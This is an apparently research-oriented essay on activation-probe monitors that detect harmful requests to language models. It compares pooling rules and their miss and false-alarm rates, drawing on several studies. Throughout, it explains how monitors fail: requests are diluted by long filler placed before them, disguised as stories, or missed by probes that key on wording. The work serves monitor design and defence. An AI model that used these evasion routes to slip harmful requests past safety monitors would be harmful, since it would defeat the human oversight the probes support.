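Most of the long harmful texts in these misuse tests are short requests surrounded by code or encyclopedia articles. This makes it easy to control how much of each text is harmful, but the results may not fully apply to real long conversations.

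Padding could make averaging look worse than it would be in practice. A harmful share of 0.01% is extreme. A user who wants working help with an attack will often ask follow-up questions, and each one adds harmful tokens. The model's replies and the later turns may also refer back to the request, which could raise the scores of their tokens.

These tests could also make the alternatives look better, because a request for malware stands out more against somebody else's code repository than in a long, legitimate discussion of network security. The long harmless prompts in the Gemini experiment were all coding requests with code around them, so the running average's 13.55% false-alarm rate applies only to code. It flagged far more of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

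Chen and colleagues checked whether their own result depended on Wikipedia. They repeated the test on six guardrails with three other kinds of filler, and detection fell every time as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words:

| Filler | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Source code | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% |

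The decline is not limited to encyclopedia text, and it was steepest with real chats. But even there, the harmful sample was inserted into an unrelated conversation, so the surrounding turns didn't lead up to it or follow from it. Chen and colleagues name naturally occurring long interactions as the next thing to collect. Such data would be harder to find and label. If a user spends thirty turns building a cover story for one request, it isn't obvious which tokens belong to the harmful passage.

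## When harmful intent sits inside a story

A user can disguise a harmful request by recasting it as part of a story instead of adding pages of unrelated text. The prompt stays short, yet probes miss far more of these requests than of plain ones. Averaging causes some of the misses, but probably not all of them.

### Miss rates on stories

Kramár and colleagues included 431 such prompts in their Gemini tests, each a cyberattack request that a language model had rewritten as a story. Rewriting can make a harmful request harmless, so a grading model compared Gemini's reply to each story with the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A story counted only if the reply to it was at least as harmful as the reply to the original request.

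The study counts an attack as successful only if it also gets past the monitor. If the study selected its test prompts by the same rule, the miss rates below are higher than they would be for all such stories.

The table shows three probe designs, each scored in two ways, and two language models prompted to act as classifiers. Kramár and colleagues selected the windowed probe with ten-token windows for further experiments.

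| Monitor | Scoring rule | Stories missed | Plain short attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | Short hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Mean of all tokens | 47.56% | 13.69% | 8.20% | 11.41% |
| Linear probe | Highest running average | 14.15% | 11.37% | 75.41% | 16.78% |
| Attention probe | Learned weighted average | 43.39% | 9.98% | 3.28% | 10.07% |
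| Attention probe | Highest single tokens | 3.94% | 8.35% | 70.49% | 17.45% |
| Windowed probe | Best ten-token window | 42.46% | 8.58% | 11.48% | 6.71% |
| Windowed probe | Highest single tokens | 22.97% | 8.12% | 11.48% | 12.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 20.65% | 8.58% | 19.67% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 33.87% | 16.01% | 13.11% | 6.71% |

Scoring the linear probe by its running average instead of its mean cuts the share of stories it misses from 47.56% to 14.15%, but the running average also flags 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It flags few everyday coding requests but seems to react to almost any extended discussion of security, which a story about a cyberattack is likely to contain. Part of its gain therefore probably comes from the subject of the stories rather than their intent, so the lower miss rate alone doesn't show that averaging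 hid the evidence in most of the stories the mean missed. The attention probe shows the same tradeoff when its highest-scoring tokens determine the score.

The multi-turn percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations (46 of 61 is 75.41%), so the exact rates are uncertain. But the running average flagged 46 of them and the mean flagged 5, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

A bigger problem is that the study includes no harmless stories, so a monitor that flagged every thriller about hackers would score very well on these 431 prompts.

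### How much averaging explains

On stories, the windowed probe missed 42.46% of the 431 prompts, only 22 fewer than the mean. This suggests that averaging over the whole text is not the main problem there. If it were, the windowed probe should have done much better than the mean, as it did on long prompts, where it missed 3.03% of attacks and the mean missed nearly all of them. Compared with plain short attacks, the story form raised the miss rates of both probes by 34 percentage points.

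The best evidence that pooling matters comes from the same windowed probe when its highest single tokens decide the score. It then missed 22.97% of the stories, and its false-alarm rate on multi-turn conversations stayed at 11.48%. (Its false-alarm rate on short hard negatives nearly doubled, so the gain wasn't free.)

Averaging over a ten-token window can dilute evidence too. If one word reveals the attack and scores +6 while its nine neighbours score −2 each, the window's average is −1.2. The single-token rule also sums the highest scores from ten separately weighted parts of the probe, and each of those scores can come from a different token. Some of the gain may therefore come from combining evidence from different places in the story.

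Even with this rule, the probe's miss rate was nearly three times as high for stories as for plain attacks. The story form had added 34 points to the miss rate, and changing the rule removed about 19 of them, leaving about 15. This split is rough because each version of the probe has its own threshold and best starting point, and Kramár and colleagues report much wider error bars for the single-token version.

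The language models don't pool token scores, but they also missed many stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%. Pro also raised fewer false alarms on both harmless sets in the table, so part of the difference may come from a higher threshold for flagging.

Dilution could still affect the stories, even though they belong to the study's short-prompt group. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, while averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. Averaging over only the reply's tokens gave 0.932, recovering most of the difference. Taking the maximum gave only 0.885, so replacing the mean with the maximum isn't a reliable fix for short texts.

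Only Kramár and colleagues seem to have compared pooling rules on narrative prompts. The evidence for other causes comes from studies of different questions.

### Intent that no single word reveals

A story may have no sentence that states the harmful request explicitly, so that a reader recognises it only from the plot as a whole. McKenzie and colleagues explained their results on high-stakes conversations by saying that the evidence lies in the whole text, and in such a story the same explanation would apply.

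This seems to predict that the mean should do well on stories, but it had the highest miss rate in the table. The two can be reconciled if the model needs the whole story to infer the user's intent and that inference shows up at only a few tokens near the end. Averaging would then dilute those tokens' scores.

Context helps a probe distinguish harmless fiction from harmful requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a user who wants believable disease names for a science-fiction novel. An existing windowed probe flagged the request because of names such as "Neo-Ebola", while a probe trained to require support from several windows correctly did not. But most of the probes in the study still flagged questions about how to progress in a game about spreading a virus. Requiring several windows to agree could also make a probe miss a story in which harmful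 intent is evident only once.

### A signal that fades in later layers

The evidence may also disappear inside the model before the probe reads it. In *Truth Lies Deep*, Rahman (2026) trained probes on explicit harmful requests and harmless prompts, then tested them on 100 harmful requests disguised as, for example, film scripts or educational role-play. The models were versions of Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

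Probes at about 15% of the model's depth detected 58% to 65% of the disguised requests. Probes at the final layer detected as few as 18% on Phi-3 and 22% on Gemma. In a layer-by-layer test on Phi-3, the estimated probability of harm stayed above 60% up to layer 10, dropped between layers 10 and 12, and was close to zero at the final layer. Rahman's explanation is that the early layers represent the request as harmful and later layers represent it as part of a safe narrative.

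If larger models behave this way, a probe builder who chooses the wrong layer could lose the evidence before pooling. Kramár and colleagues read a layer halfway through Gemini, which would come after the drop if the drop occurred at the same relative depth there.

However, the experiment is weak evidence for this. It reports no false-alarm rates, so the early probes may flag more text of every kind, harmful or not. It also doesn't state which tokens the probes read, which can change how well a layer appears to perform. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, a probe for errors in prompts was near chance at the earliest layer when it read the last token, but reached an AUROC of about 0.91 there when it averaged over tokens. An early probe that averages may be detecting which words are present rather than what the user wants.

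In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found the opposite trend in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a separate harm direction at each layer and measured how strongly the last token's activation pointed along it. For harmful prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), this signal rose steadily with depth. Their training data included jailbreaks, whereas Rahman's contained only explicit requests. The late layers may therefore still contain evidence of harm, but in a form that a probe trained on explicit requests doesn't detect. The two studies also used different models and attacks, so this remains a guess.

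The loss of probe performance at late layers also does not seem to be general. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.9 for detecting harmful intent at both early and final layers, though not specifically on stories.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but received a harmful answer. A probe may therefore be able to detect harmful intent inside a story even when the model complies.

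### Probes that learned words and phrasing

A probe may never have learned to detect intent. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activation, so averaging could not have caused any of the classifiers' failures.

The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets, but they detected between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection. On another collection they weren't trained on, probes at the first, middle and last layers all did badly, and the first layer was the worst in each of the three models tested.

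To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful words in each request with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless, but 83% to 100% after a language model rephrased the same content. They had evidently learned how harmful requests in their training data were phrased. They had also learned individual words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

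A story is phrased differently from a plain request, so a probe that relies on phrasing may score every token low. Changing the pooling rule can't help then, because there is no high score to preserve. When asked directly, the language models correctly labelled at least 96% of the explicit harmful requests, so the classifiers were failing to use information that the models had.

This shows what can go wrong with narrow training data. Each classifier learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 examples from each, and the two datasets often differed in style. The Gemini probes trained on more varied data, including hard negatives, which should make keyword matching less useful. But their training data contained no stories like those in the test.

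*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports an even larger effect of vocabulary. Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far below chance, so the probes now ranked most harmful prompts below harmless ones. Perhaps the probes associated the remaining words in the harmful prompts with harmless text. The paper also introduces pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and standard probes did badly on these too.

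### How to diagnose a missed story

When a probe misses harmful intent in a story, its builder can test for these causes separately. This mainly requires a harmless story on the same subject, of similar length and sharing as many words as possible. Without that comparison, a high score on the word "malware" could mean either that the probe detected the intent or that it reacts to the word.

1. **Plot the token scores of both stories.** Raw scores are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them to the scale used in *Segment-Level Coherence*. For each token, compute the share of known harmful conversations whose highest score is below that token's score. At 2%, the token scores lower than the peak of almost every known attack. At 60%, it is as suspicious as the peak of a typical attack.

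2. **Score both stories again with the same weights and a different pooling rule.** Try the maximum and a short window, and give each rule its own threshold, set to the same false-alarm rate on a separate set of harmless stories. With a shared threshold, the maximum will catch more stories just because it is never lower than the mean.

3. **Train new probes at several other layers.** Weights from one layer don't apply to another. Keep the training data and the pooling rule fixed, so that only the layer changes.

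4. **Add harmful and harmless stories to the training data and retrain at the original layer.** Leave out the missed story and its harmless counterpart. This helps separate a poor choice of layer from poor training data, which can look the same in step 3.

Suppose the harmful story that the probe missed has 800 tokens, of which 20 consecutive ones score +6 and the rest score −2. Its mean score is −1.8, but its highest-scoring ten-token window averages +6. If the highest window in a harmless story on the same subject averages −1, the probe detected the harmful passage, but averaging over the whole story diluted its score. If the harmless story's highest window also averages +6, the probe is reacting to the subject rather than the intent, and a windowed rule would flag both stories.

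| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A few high scores in the harmful story only, and another pooling rule catches it | Averaging |
| Equally high scores in both stories | The probe reacts to vocabulary |
| No peak, but higher scores throughout the harmful story | The evidence is spread out, and the threshold may be too high for stories |
| No difference at the original layer, even after retraining, but a clear one at another layer | The choice of layer |
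| No difference at any layer until the training data include stories | The probe learned the phrasing of plain requests |
| No difference even then | The model may not represent the intent, or the label may be wrong |

Step 2 can mislead if the original probe was trained only on last-token activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied such probes to every token and took the maximum score, which performed worse than the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. Low scores in the middle of a story may therefore only mean that the probe was never trained on tokens in that position. A linear probe trained on averaged activations is safer here, because every token contributed to its training.

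One pair of stories isn't enough to confirm a cause, though it can suggest one. Five layers and four pooling rules give 20 combinations to try, and in each one a useless probe has an even chance of scoring the harmful story higher. A better approach is to choose the most promising combination on the first pair and then test it on, say, 30 new pairs. A useless probe would score the harmful story higher in 21 or more of those pairs only about 2% of the time.

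## Taking the highest score, over tokens or short windows

If averaging turns out to be what hides a harmful passage, the simplest replacement is hard maximum pooling, which gives a conversation the score of its highest-scoring token:

score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

In the 20-turn example, the harmful tokens score +6 and all the others score −2, so the maximum is +6. The maximum is still +6 if the same harmful turn is in a conversation of 20,000 tokens or a million, so a threshold of 0 flags all three conversations.

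An attacker can't lower the maximum score by adding text after the request, because later text doesn't change earlier activations. Text placed before the request could still lower it, because the activations at the request depend on what precedes them.

The maximum also suits live monitoring. The monitor only has to store the highest score so far, and it can raise the alarm at the token that crosses the threshold, so a reviewer knows where to look. But the maximum never falls, so a harmless conversation that triggers the alarm once stays flagged however it continues.

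### What the maximum costs in false alarms

Let p be the probability that a harmless token scores above the threshold. If tokens are independent, a harmless text of n tokens escapes only when all n of them stay below it, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.00001, or one token in 100,000, the monitor flags about 2% of harmless texts with 2,000 tokens, 18% of those with 20,000 and over 99.9% of those with 900,000. A builder who tested only on short texts might accept the 2% rate and deploy a monitor that flags nearly every harmless text of 900,000 tokens. To keep the rate at 1% for texts of that length, p would have to be about one in 90 million.

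The threshold may not have to rise much to achieve this. Suppose harmless token scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example. A threshold of 6.5 then gives p = 0.00001, and a threshold of 9.2 gives p of about one in 90 million. If the scores of the 100 harmful tokens vary by the same amount around +6, at least one will exceed 9.2 more than 99% of the time. Under these assumptions, the maximum still separates harmful from harmless texts at 900,000 tokens, far beyond the length at which the mean fails.

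But the highest scores in harmless text often come from particular words rather than random fluctuations. Words such as "bomb" in the dessert recipe can score as high as real harm, so a threshold high enough to exclude them would also miss many harmful passages.

Correlation between tokens makes the false-alarm rate lower than the formula predicts, partly because false alarms come in clumps. If a code repository uses a suspicious-looking function name 50 times, all 50 uses may fire, but the monitor flags the text only once. At p = 0.00001, a text of 900,000 tokens contains 9 firing tokens on average. If they come in clumps of 50, the average is 0.18 clumps per text, and the false-alarm rate is about 16%.

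Second, some texts may be much more prone to false alarms than others. If the probe fires only on the 10% of texts that discuss security, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 10%, however long the texts are.

The running-average probe in the Gemini experiment shows how large this effect can be. It flagged 1.01% of short harmless coding requests and 13.55% of long harmless prompts, which were requests from the same set with code added. If the short requests averaged 10,000 tokens, the upper limit for the study's short attacks, a long prompt would offer about 90 times as many chances for a false alarm. If those chances were independent, the probe would flag 60% of the long prompts, or more if the short requests averaged fewer tokens. The observed rate was much lower, so either the false alarms were strongly correlated or the added code triggered fewer of them per token than the requests did.

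### Adding up several maxima

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested max pooling over activations instead of token scores. They used a version of GPT-4o and tasks such as detecting harassment and violence. Their probes performed worse when they took the largest value of each raw activation dimension across tokens than when they read only the last token.

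Taking the highest value did help on most tasks when the activations were first passed through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. This one had about 512,000 features, with about 64 active per token. A feature often has a recognisable meaning, so its highest value indicates whether the thing it represents occurred anywhere in the text. A single number in the raw activation usually has no such meaning.

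MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, takes maxima over features that the probe learns for its own task. A small neural network first turns each token's activation into a shorter vector y. The probe has several scoring heads, each with its own weights v, and each head scores every token. MultiMax takes the highest score from each head and adds them:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Suppose one head gives three tokens the scores 4, −1 and 0, and another gives them −2, 1 and 3. MultiMax adds each head's highest score, 4 and 3, to get 7. Adding the heads token by token would give 2, 0 and 3, with a maximum of 3. MultiMax can thus combine a clue at the start of a prompt with another at the end. It also combines clues that are unrelated, which becomes more likely as the text gets longer.

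The researchers trained three versions on short inputs and tested them on the prompts of about 900,000 tokens:

| Version | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless coding requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| Trained with attention, scored with the maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% | 1.88% |
| Trained with the maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 1.12% |

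All three detect nearly every attack, but the third also flags four out of five harmless prompts. The published miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. With a set that size, a 0.4% miss rate is one missed attack, and a measured rate of zero could still mean a true rate of up to about 1.3%.

Adding more heads probably increases false alarms because the probe adds up each head's highest score, which tends to rise with text length. If a head's scores on harmless tokens are independent and normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest will average about 3.4 in a text of 2,000 tokens and 4.9 in one of 900,000. That rise of 1.5 per head adds about 15 to the total with ten heads and 30 with twenty, while the threshold stays at the level set on short texts.

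The second version shows the harm in changing the rule after training. An attention probe learns scores for use in a weighted average, where a stray high score on an unimportant token has little effect. Once the maximum replaces the average, that score can determine the result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* provides further evidence that this switch can hurt performance. One of its variants computed a direction from averaged activations and then took the maximum token score, and it never beat reading the last token. The running-average probe is also trained with a mean and scored with a maximum, but it smooths the scores first.

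Keeping features separate until after the maximum is sometimes only slightly better than pooling token scores. In Fujikawa and Sato's tests on long answers, the maximum over learned features had the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. But on the largest model and longest answers, it scored 0.788, compared with 0.783 for HaMI, which combines the scores of individual tokens.

### Smoothing the scores first

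In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues smooth scores by averaging them over windows to make it harder for one token with a spuriously high activation to flag a whole sequence.

One method is the exponential moving average from the 2025 Anthropic study, which gives the new score and the previous average equal weight and keeps the highest value reached. Suppose a harmless text scores −2 throughout except for one token at +6. The average sits at −2 until the spike and then becomes

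½ × 6 + ½ × (−2) = +2

Over the next two tokens the score falls to 0 and then −1, but the monitor has already recorded +2, so with a threshold of 0 it raises a false alarm.

The other method is the maximum of rolling means, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced for probes. The monitor averages the scores in every run of T consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages:

score = maxᵢ (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊T₋₁)/T

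With T = 10, the best window that contains the spike averages

(6 + 9 × (−2))/10 = −1.2

This is below the threshold, and at least three of the ten tokens would have to score +6 for the average to cross it. The dilution formula still applies, but to ten tokens instead of the whole text.

The moving average fires on one token because it gives the new score a weight of 0.5, which Cunningham and colleagues chose after preliminary experiments. With a weight of 0.1, the spike would lift the average only to −1.2, as in a ten-token window, and crossing 0 would again take three +6 tokens in a row. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* uses a weight of 0.1 and applies it to scores already smoothed over 16-token windows.

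Builders also have to choose whether to average probabilities or raw scores. The Anthropic study first converts each score to a probability with the sigmoid function, while Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores. In the example, the probabilities are 0.12 for ordinary tokens and 0.998 for the spike, so the average rises to 0.56, just above a threshold of 0.5. A higher spike can't raise the average beyond 0.56, because a probability can't exceed 1. A threshold of 0.6 therefore prevents false alarms from isolated tokens in this text, and a threshold of 0.9 requires four +6 tokens in a row. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a spike of +20 would raise their average to 9.

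The average's starting value also affects the final score. Both studies start it at 0, which means "certainly harmless" on the probability scale. On the raw scale, 0 is much higher than a typical harmless score. A text that scores −2 throughout therefore has an average of −1 at its first token, and because the monitor keeps the highest value, −1 becomes the text's final score. Starting the average at the first token's score avoids this.

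### Choosing the window length

A longer window is less affected by stray high-scoring tokens, but it dilutes any harmful passage shorter than itself. The table compares the rules on three texts. In the first, a single harmless token scores +6. The second contains a harmful phrase of five tokens that all score +6. The third contains a harmful turn of 100 tokens in which every fifth token scores +6 and the ordinary words between them score −1. All other tokens in the three texts score −2.

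| Rule | One stray token | Five-token harmful phrase | 100-token harmful turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Moving average, weight 0.5 | +2 | +5.75 | +2.6 |
| 10-token window | −1.2 | +2 | +0.4 |
| 40-token window | −1.8 | −1 | +0.4 |
| 400-token window | −1.98 | −1.9 | −1.4 |

The highest token score doesn't distinguish these texts. The moving average gives the stray token 2 and the 100-token turn 2.6, so no threshold would leave much of a margin between them. The 10-token window separates the two by 1.6 and also catches the short phrase. The 40-token window widens the gap to 2.2 but misses the phrase at a threshold of 0, and the 400-token window misses both harmful passages.

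Longer windows also reduce ordinary fluctuation. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.63. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% in a harmless text of 900,000 tokens, the threshold must be 9.2 for single tokens, but only 1.5 for ten-token windows and −0.2 for 40-token windows. A longer window therefore makes it easier to catch a moderately suspicious passage, provided that the passage fills the window.

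These thresholds are optimistic because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so a window averages out less of the fluctuation. A window also can't remove differences between whole conversations. If a harmless discussion of malware scores high for 50 tokens in a row, a 10-token window will flag it just as the highest token would.

Published window lengths range from 10 tokens (Kramár and colleagues) to 40 (McKenzie and colleagues); *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses 16. A sensible starting length is that of the shortest harmful passage the monitor has to catch, perhaps a one-line request of 15 tokens. The builder also needs a rule for texts shorter than the window, such as averaging all their token scores.

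### The windowed probe selected for Gemini

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, combines windows with learned weights. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network with two layers of 100 units transforms each token's activation.
2. Each of ten heads gives the token a value, which plays the role of a token score, and a positive weight for how much the token should count.
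3. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, the probe computes the weighted average of the values.
4. The highest of these averages becomes the score.

For one head, the average in a window is

(Σ αⱼvⱼ)/(Σ αⱼ)

where αⱼ is the weight and vⱼ the value of token j, and both sums run over the ten tokens. Tokens outside the window don't appear in the formula, so a million tokens of code can't take weight away from a harmful passage.

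The weights within a window can strengthen or suppress a spike. If the token at +6 has the same weight as its nine neighbours at −2, the average is −1.2, as before. If it has five times their weight, the average is (5 × 6 + 9 × (−2))/14, or about +0.9, and the window crosses a threshold of 0. A single suspicious token can therefore trigger this probe more easily than a plain rolling mean, but a word such as "emergency" will have little effect if the probe has learned to give it a low weight.

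The published formula covers a single head and doesn't specify how to combine the ten heads. A builder could add the heads' averages within each window and then take the maximum, so all the evidence must come from the same ten tokens. Taking each head's maximum before adding would let the evidence come from different parts of the text, as in MultiMax. The second order would probably cause more false alarms on long texts.

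Although trained only on short inputs, the probe missed 7 of 231 attacks (3.03%) and flagged 10 of 812 harmless prompts (1.23%) on long ones. With counts this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, and the true false-positive rate from 0.6% to 2.3%. An attention probe without windows did about as well (1.34% and 1.17%), but only after the researchers trained it on long inputs, at 22 times the cost.

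Scoring the same windowed probe by its heads' highest single tokens gave 1.73% misses and 1.85% false alarms, far fewer false alarms than the other MultiMax probes. Training with windows may have made isolated high scores rarer, so that taking the maximum causes fewer false alarms. With 20 heads, however, single-token scoring again gave a higher false-alarm rate, 6.53%, compared with 1.0% under windowed scoring.

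The researchers found related designs by using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well, to try about 2,500 probe designs. An early result was MultiMax with an extra learned weight for each head, and the final design used both the highest and the lowest value of each feature. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. This result is weaker evidence that training on short inputs is enough, because the search used some long texts to choose designs.

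### How firm the comparison is

Kramár and colleagues tested whether the selected probe's advantage could be due to lucky starting points. They repeatedly resampled the results from each design's 100 random starts. In each resample, they picked the start with the lowest validation error for each design and compared the selected probe's test error with its rivals'. The selected probe beat the averaging probe and the running average in every resample, the attention probe in more than 99.6% and MultiMax in more than 99.9%.

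The test results don't show which of the best designs is better. The selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51% of resamples and its own single-token version in 48%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers preferred windowed scoring partly because the single-token version had much larger error bars. MultiMax also depended heavily on its starting point. Its overall test error was 7.6% for the median start and 5.4% for the chosen one, compared with 2.7% and 2.6% for the selected probe.

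The resampling also keeps the test prompts fixed. It shows what would happen if the researchers retrained the probes, but not how the probes would do on new attacks or a different kind of misuse.

Another limit is that the comparison uses one overall error, which depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Applying the stated weights once to each published error rate still puts the selected probe ahead, at 4.2% against 7.3% for the attention probe, with the running average and the mean further behind. But an earlier version of the study weighted misses only a fifth as heavily. There the two probes nearly tied, with overall errors of 0.88% for the selected probe and 0.94% for the attention probe, even though the selected probe missed 10% of the long attacks and the attention probe missed 92%.

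That earlier weighting also produced stricter thresholds, which helps show how many of the false alarms on long texts came from thresholds that were too low. Each pair in the table gives the long attacks missed, then the long harmless prompts flagged.

| Probe | Main weighting | Earlier, stricter weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Running average | 1.73% / 13.55% | 4.76% / 4.19% |
| MultiMax, trained with the maximum | 0.4% / 7.76% | 3.90% / 3.33% |
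| MultiMax, trained with attention | 0.0% / 43.97% | 2.16% / 3.82% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% / 82.14% | 0.87% / 23.40% |
| Selected probe, windowed scoring | 3.03% / 1.23% | 9.96% / 0.37% |
| Selected probe, single-token scoring | 1.73% / 1.85% | 4.76% / 0.49% |

For the attention-trained MultiMax, the stricter weighting cut false alarms from 44% to 4% and raised the miss rate by only about two percentage points. Most of its false alarms therefore came from a threshold that was too low for long texts, rather than from a failure to separate attacks from harmless code. This is expected if maximum scores grow with text length and the threshold is set on short prompts.

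The windowed design still has an advantage after allowing for this. Under the stricter weighting, the running average and the single-token version of the selected probe both missed 4.76% of long attacks, but the running average flagged 4.19% of harmless prompts and the selected probe 0.49%. With windowed scoring and the main weighting, the selected probe had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the maximum-trained MultiMax had under the stricter weighting.

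The two columns don't always describe the same trained probe, because the weighting also decides which of the 100 starts to keep. A 20-head windowed probe with single-token scoring flagged 6.53% of long harmless prompts under the main weighting and 19.33% under the stricter one. A higher threshold on the same probe could not have increased that rate, so the stricter weighting must have selected a different start. Validation on short prompts did not reveal that this start would flag about three times as many long harmless prompts.

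## Learned weights: attention and softmax pooling

A windowed probe only works well if the builder chooses a suitable window length. Softmax and attention pooling instead take a weighted average over the whole text, with weights that depend on the tokens, so a short harmful passage can count for more than its share of the tokens. But every harmless token keeps some weight, and in a long text these small weights can add up to a large share of the total.

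### Softmax pooling

Softmax pooling gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. A token with score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/φ), where φ is a setting called the temperature:

score = (Σ e^(sⱼ/φ) sⱼ)/(Σ e^(sⱼ/φ))

At a very high temperature all the weights are nearly equal, and the result is the mean. At a very low one, the highest-scoring token takes almost all the weight, and the result is the maximum. (*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses similar weights for another purpose, in its training loss.)

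The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 100 harmful tokens score +6 and all others score −2. The last column shows a harmless text with one stray token at +6.

| Temperature | Harmful turn in 2,000 tokens | Harmful turn in 900,000 tokens | One stray token in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | +3.9 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| 1 | +5.9 | −0.01 | +2.8 |
| 0.5 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

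In this example, no single temperature suits both the short and the long text. A temperature of 2 works well at 2,000 tokens but misses the harmful turn at 900,000. With a threshold of 0, the temperature must be just below 1 to catch that turn, and the stray token then causes a false alarm in the short text.

The effect of the temperature also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling w and b has the same effect on the softmax weights as halving φ, so training can move the rule towards the maximum even when φ is fixed. The temperature of 5 that McKenzie and colleagues used may therefore be a poor choice for another probe.

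### Attention pooling

In softmax pooling, a token that looks harmful automatically counts for more. Attention pooling separates the two with a pair of learned vectors. The query q gives each token an attention score, q·x, which determines its weight. The value vector v gives it a value, v·x, which plays the role of the token score:

score = (Σ e^(q·xⱼ) (v·xⱼ))/(Σ e^(q·xⱼ))

In a 200-token dessert recipe, the word "bomb" might score +6 and every other token −2. Softmax pooling at temperature 1 gives "bomb" 94% of the weight, and the recipe scores +5.5. An attention probe can learn to give the word no more weight than its neighbours, and the recipe then scores −1.96. The probe can also learn to give a heavy weight to low-scoring tokens, such as those in a phrase that shows a request to be innocent.

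Most attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and v. Each head computes a weighted average, and the probe adds the results. One head might give most of its weight to words about the target of an attack and another to words about the method. Kramár and colleagues first pass every activation through a small neural network, as they do in their windowed probe.

*Attention Probes* (EleutherAI, 2025) adds a learned position bias. Each head has a slope p, and the probe adds p × j to the attention score of token j. The head takes the mean if q and p are both zero, and reads only the last token if p is extremely large.

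A position bias learned on short texts could be dangerous on long ones. With p = 0.001, the first token of a 1,000-token text has 37% of the last token's weight, other things being equal. In a 900,000-token text, a token 100,000 places before the end has only 1/e¹⁰⁰ of the last token's weight, so nearly all of the head's weight falls on the last few thousand tokens.

### The advantage grows with the logarithm of length

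A head's weights sum to one, so learned weights dilute in the same way as a language model's own attention. If each of the k harmful tokens in a text of n has an attention score higher than the rest by g, it gets e^g times as much weight as a harmless token. With a and b now standing for the values of harmful and harmless tokens, and t for the threshold, the probe flags the text only if

g > ln((n − k)/k) + ln((t − b)/(a − t))

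In the 20-turn example, the advantage must exceed ln 19 + ln(1/3) = ln(19/3), or about 1.85, so each harmful token must weigh at least 6.3 times as much as a harmless one. Softmax pooling at temperature 5 gives an advantage of 8/5 = 1.6, so it narrowly misses the harmful turn. With the same 100 harmful tokens in a text of 900,000 tokens, the advantage must exceed 8.0, a weight ratio of about 3,000.

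Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the requirement. That is much slower growth than with mean pooling, where the harmful tokens' scores themselves would have to rise almost in proportion to length.

The same requirement applies to attention inside language models. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the advantage a relevant token needs grows at least with the logarithm of the context length. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) measured the effect in a network that uses a softmax to divide part of its capacity among tokens. The relevant tokens' share fell from 99.2% at a length of 128 to 67.3% at 8,192 and 6.6% at 262,144, while accuracy fell from 98% to 84% and then 3.5%. The paper's formula for the share is 1/(1 + αL), where L is the length and α is a constant. With α fitted only to the share at length 128, the formula gives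 about 66% and 6% at the two longer lengths, close to the measured values.

The requirement of 8.0 assumes that all the filler has the same attention score. Suppose instead that 1% of 900,000 tokens of code come from networking tools, and that each of these tokens gets as much weight as a token in the harmful request. These 9,000 tokens limit the request to 1.1% of the total weight, even if the rest of the code gets none. The text then scores −1.9 at best, and the probe misses it. So the probe also has to give low weight to harmless text that resembles an attack.

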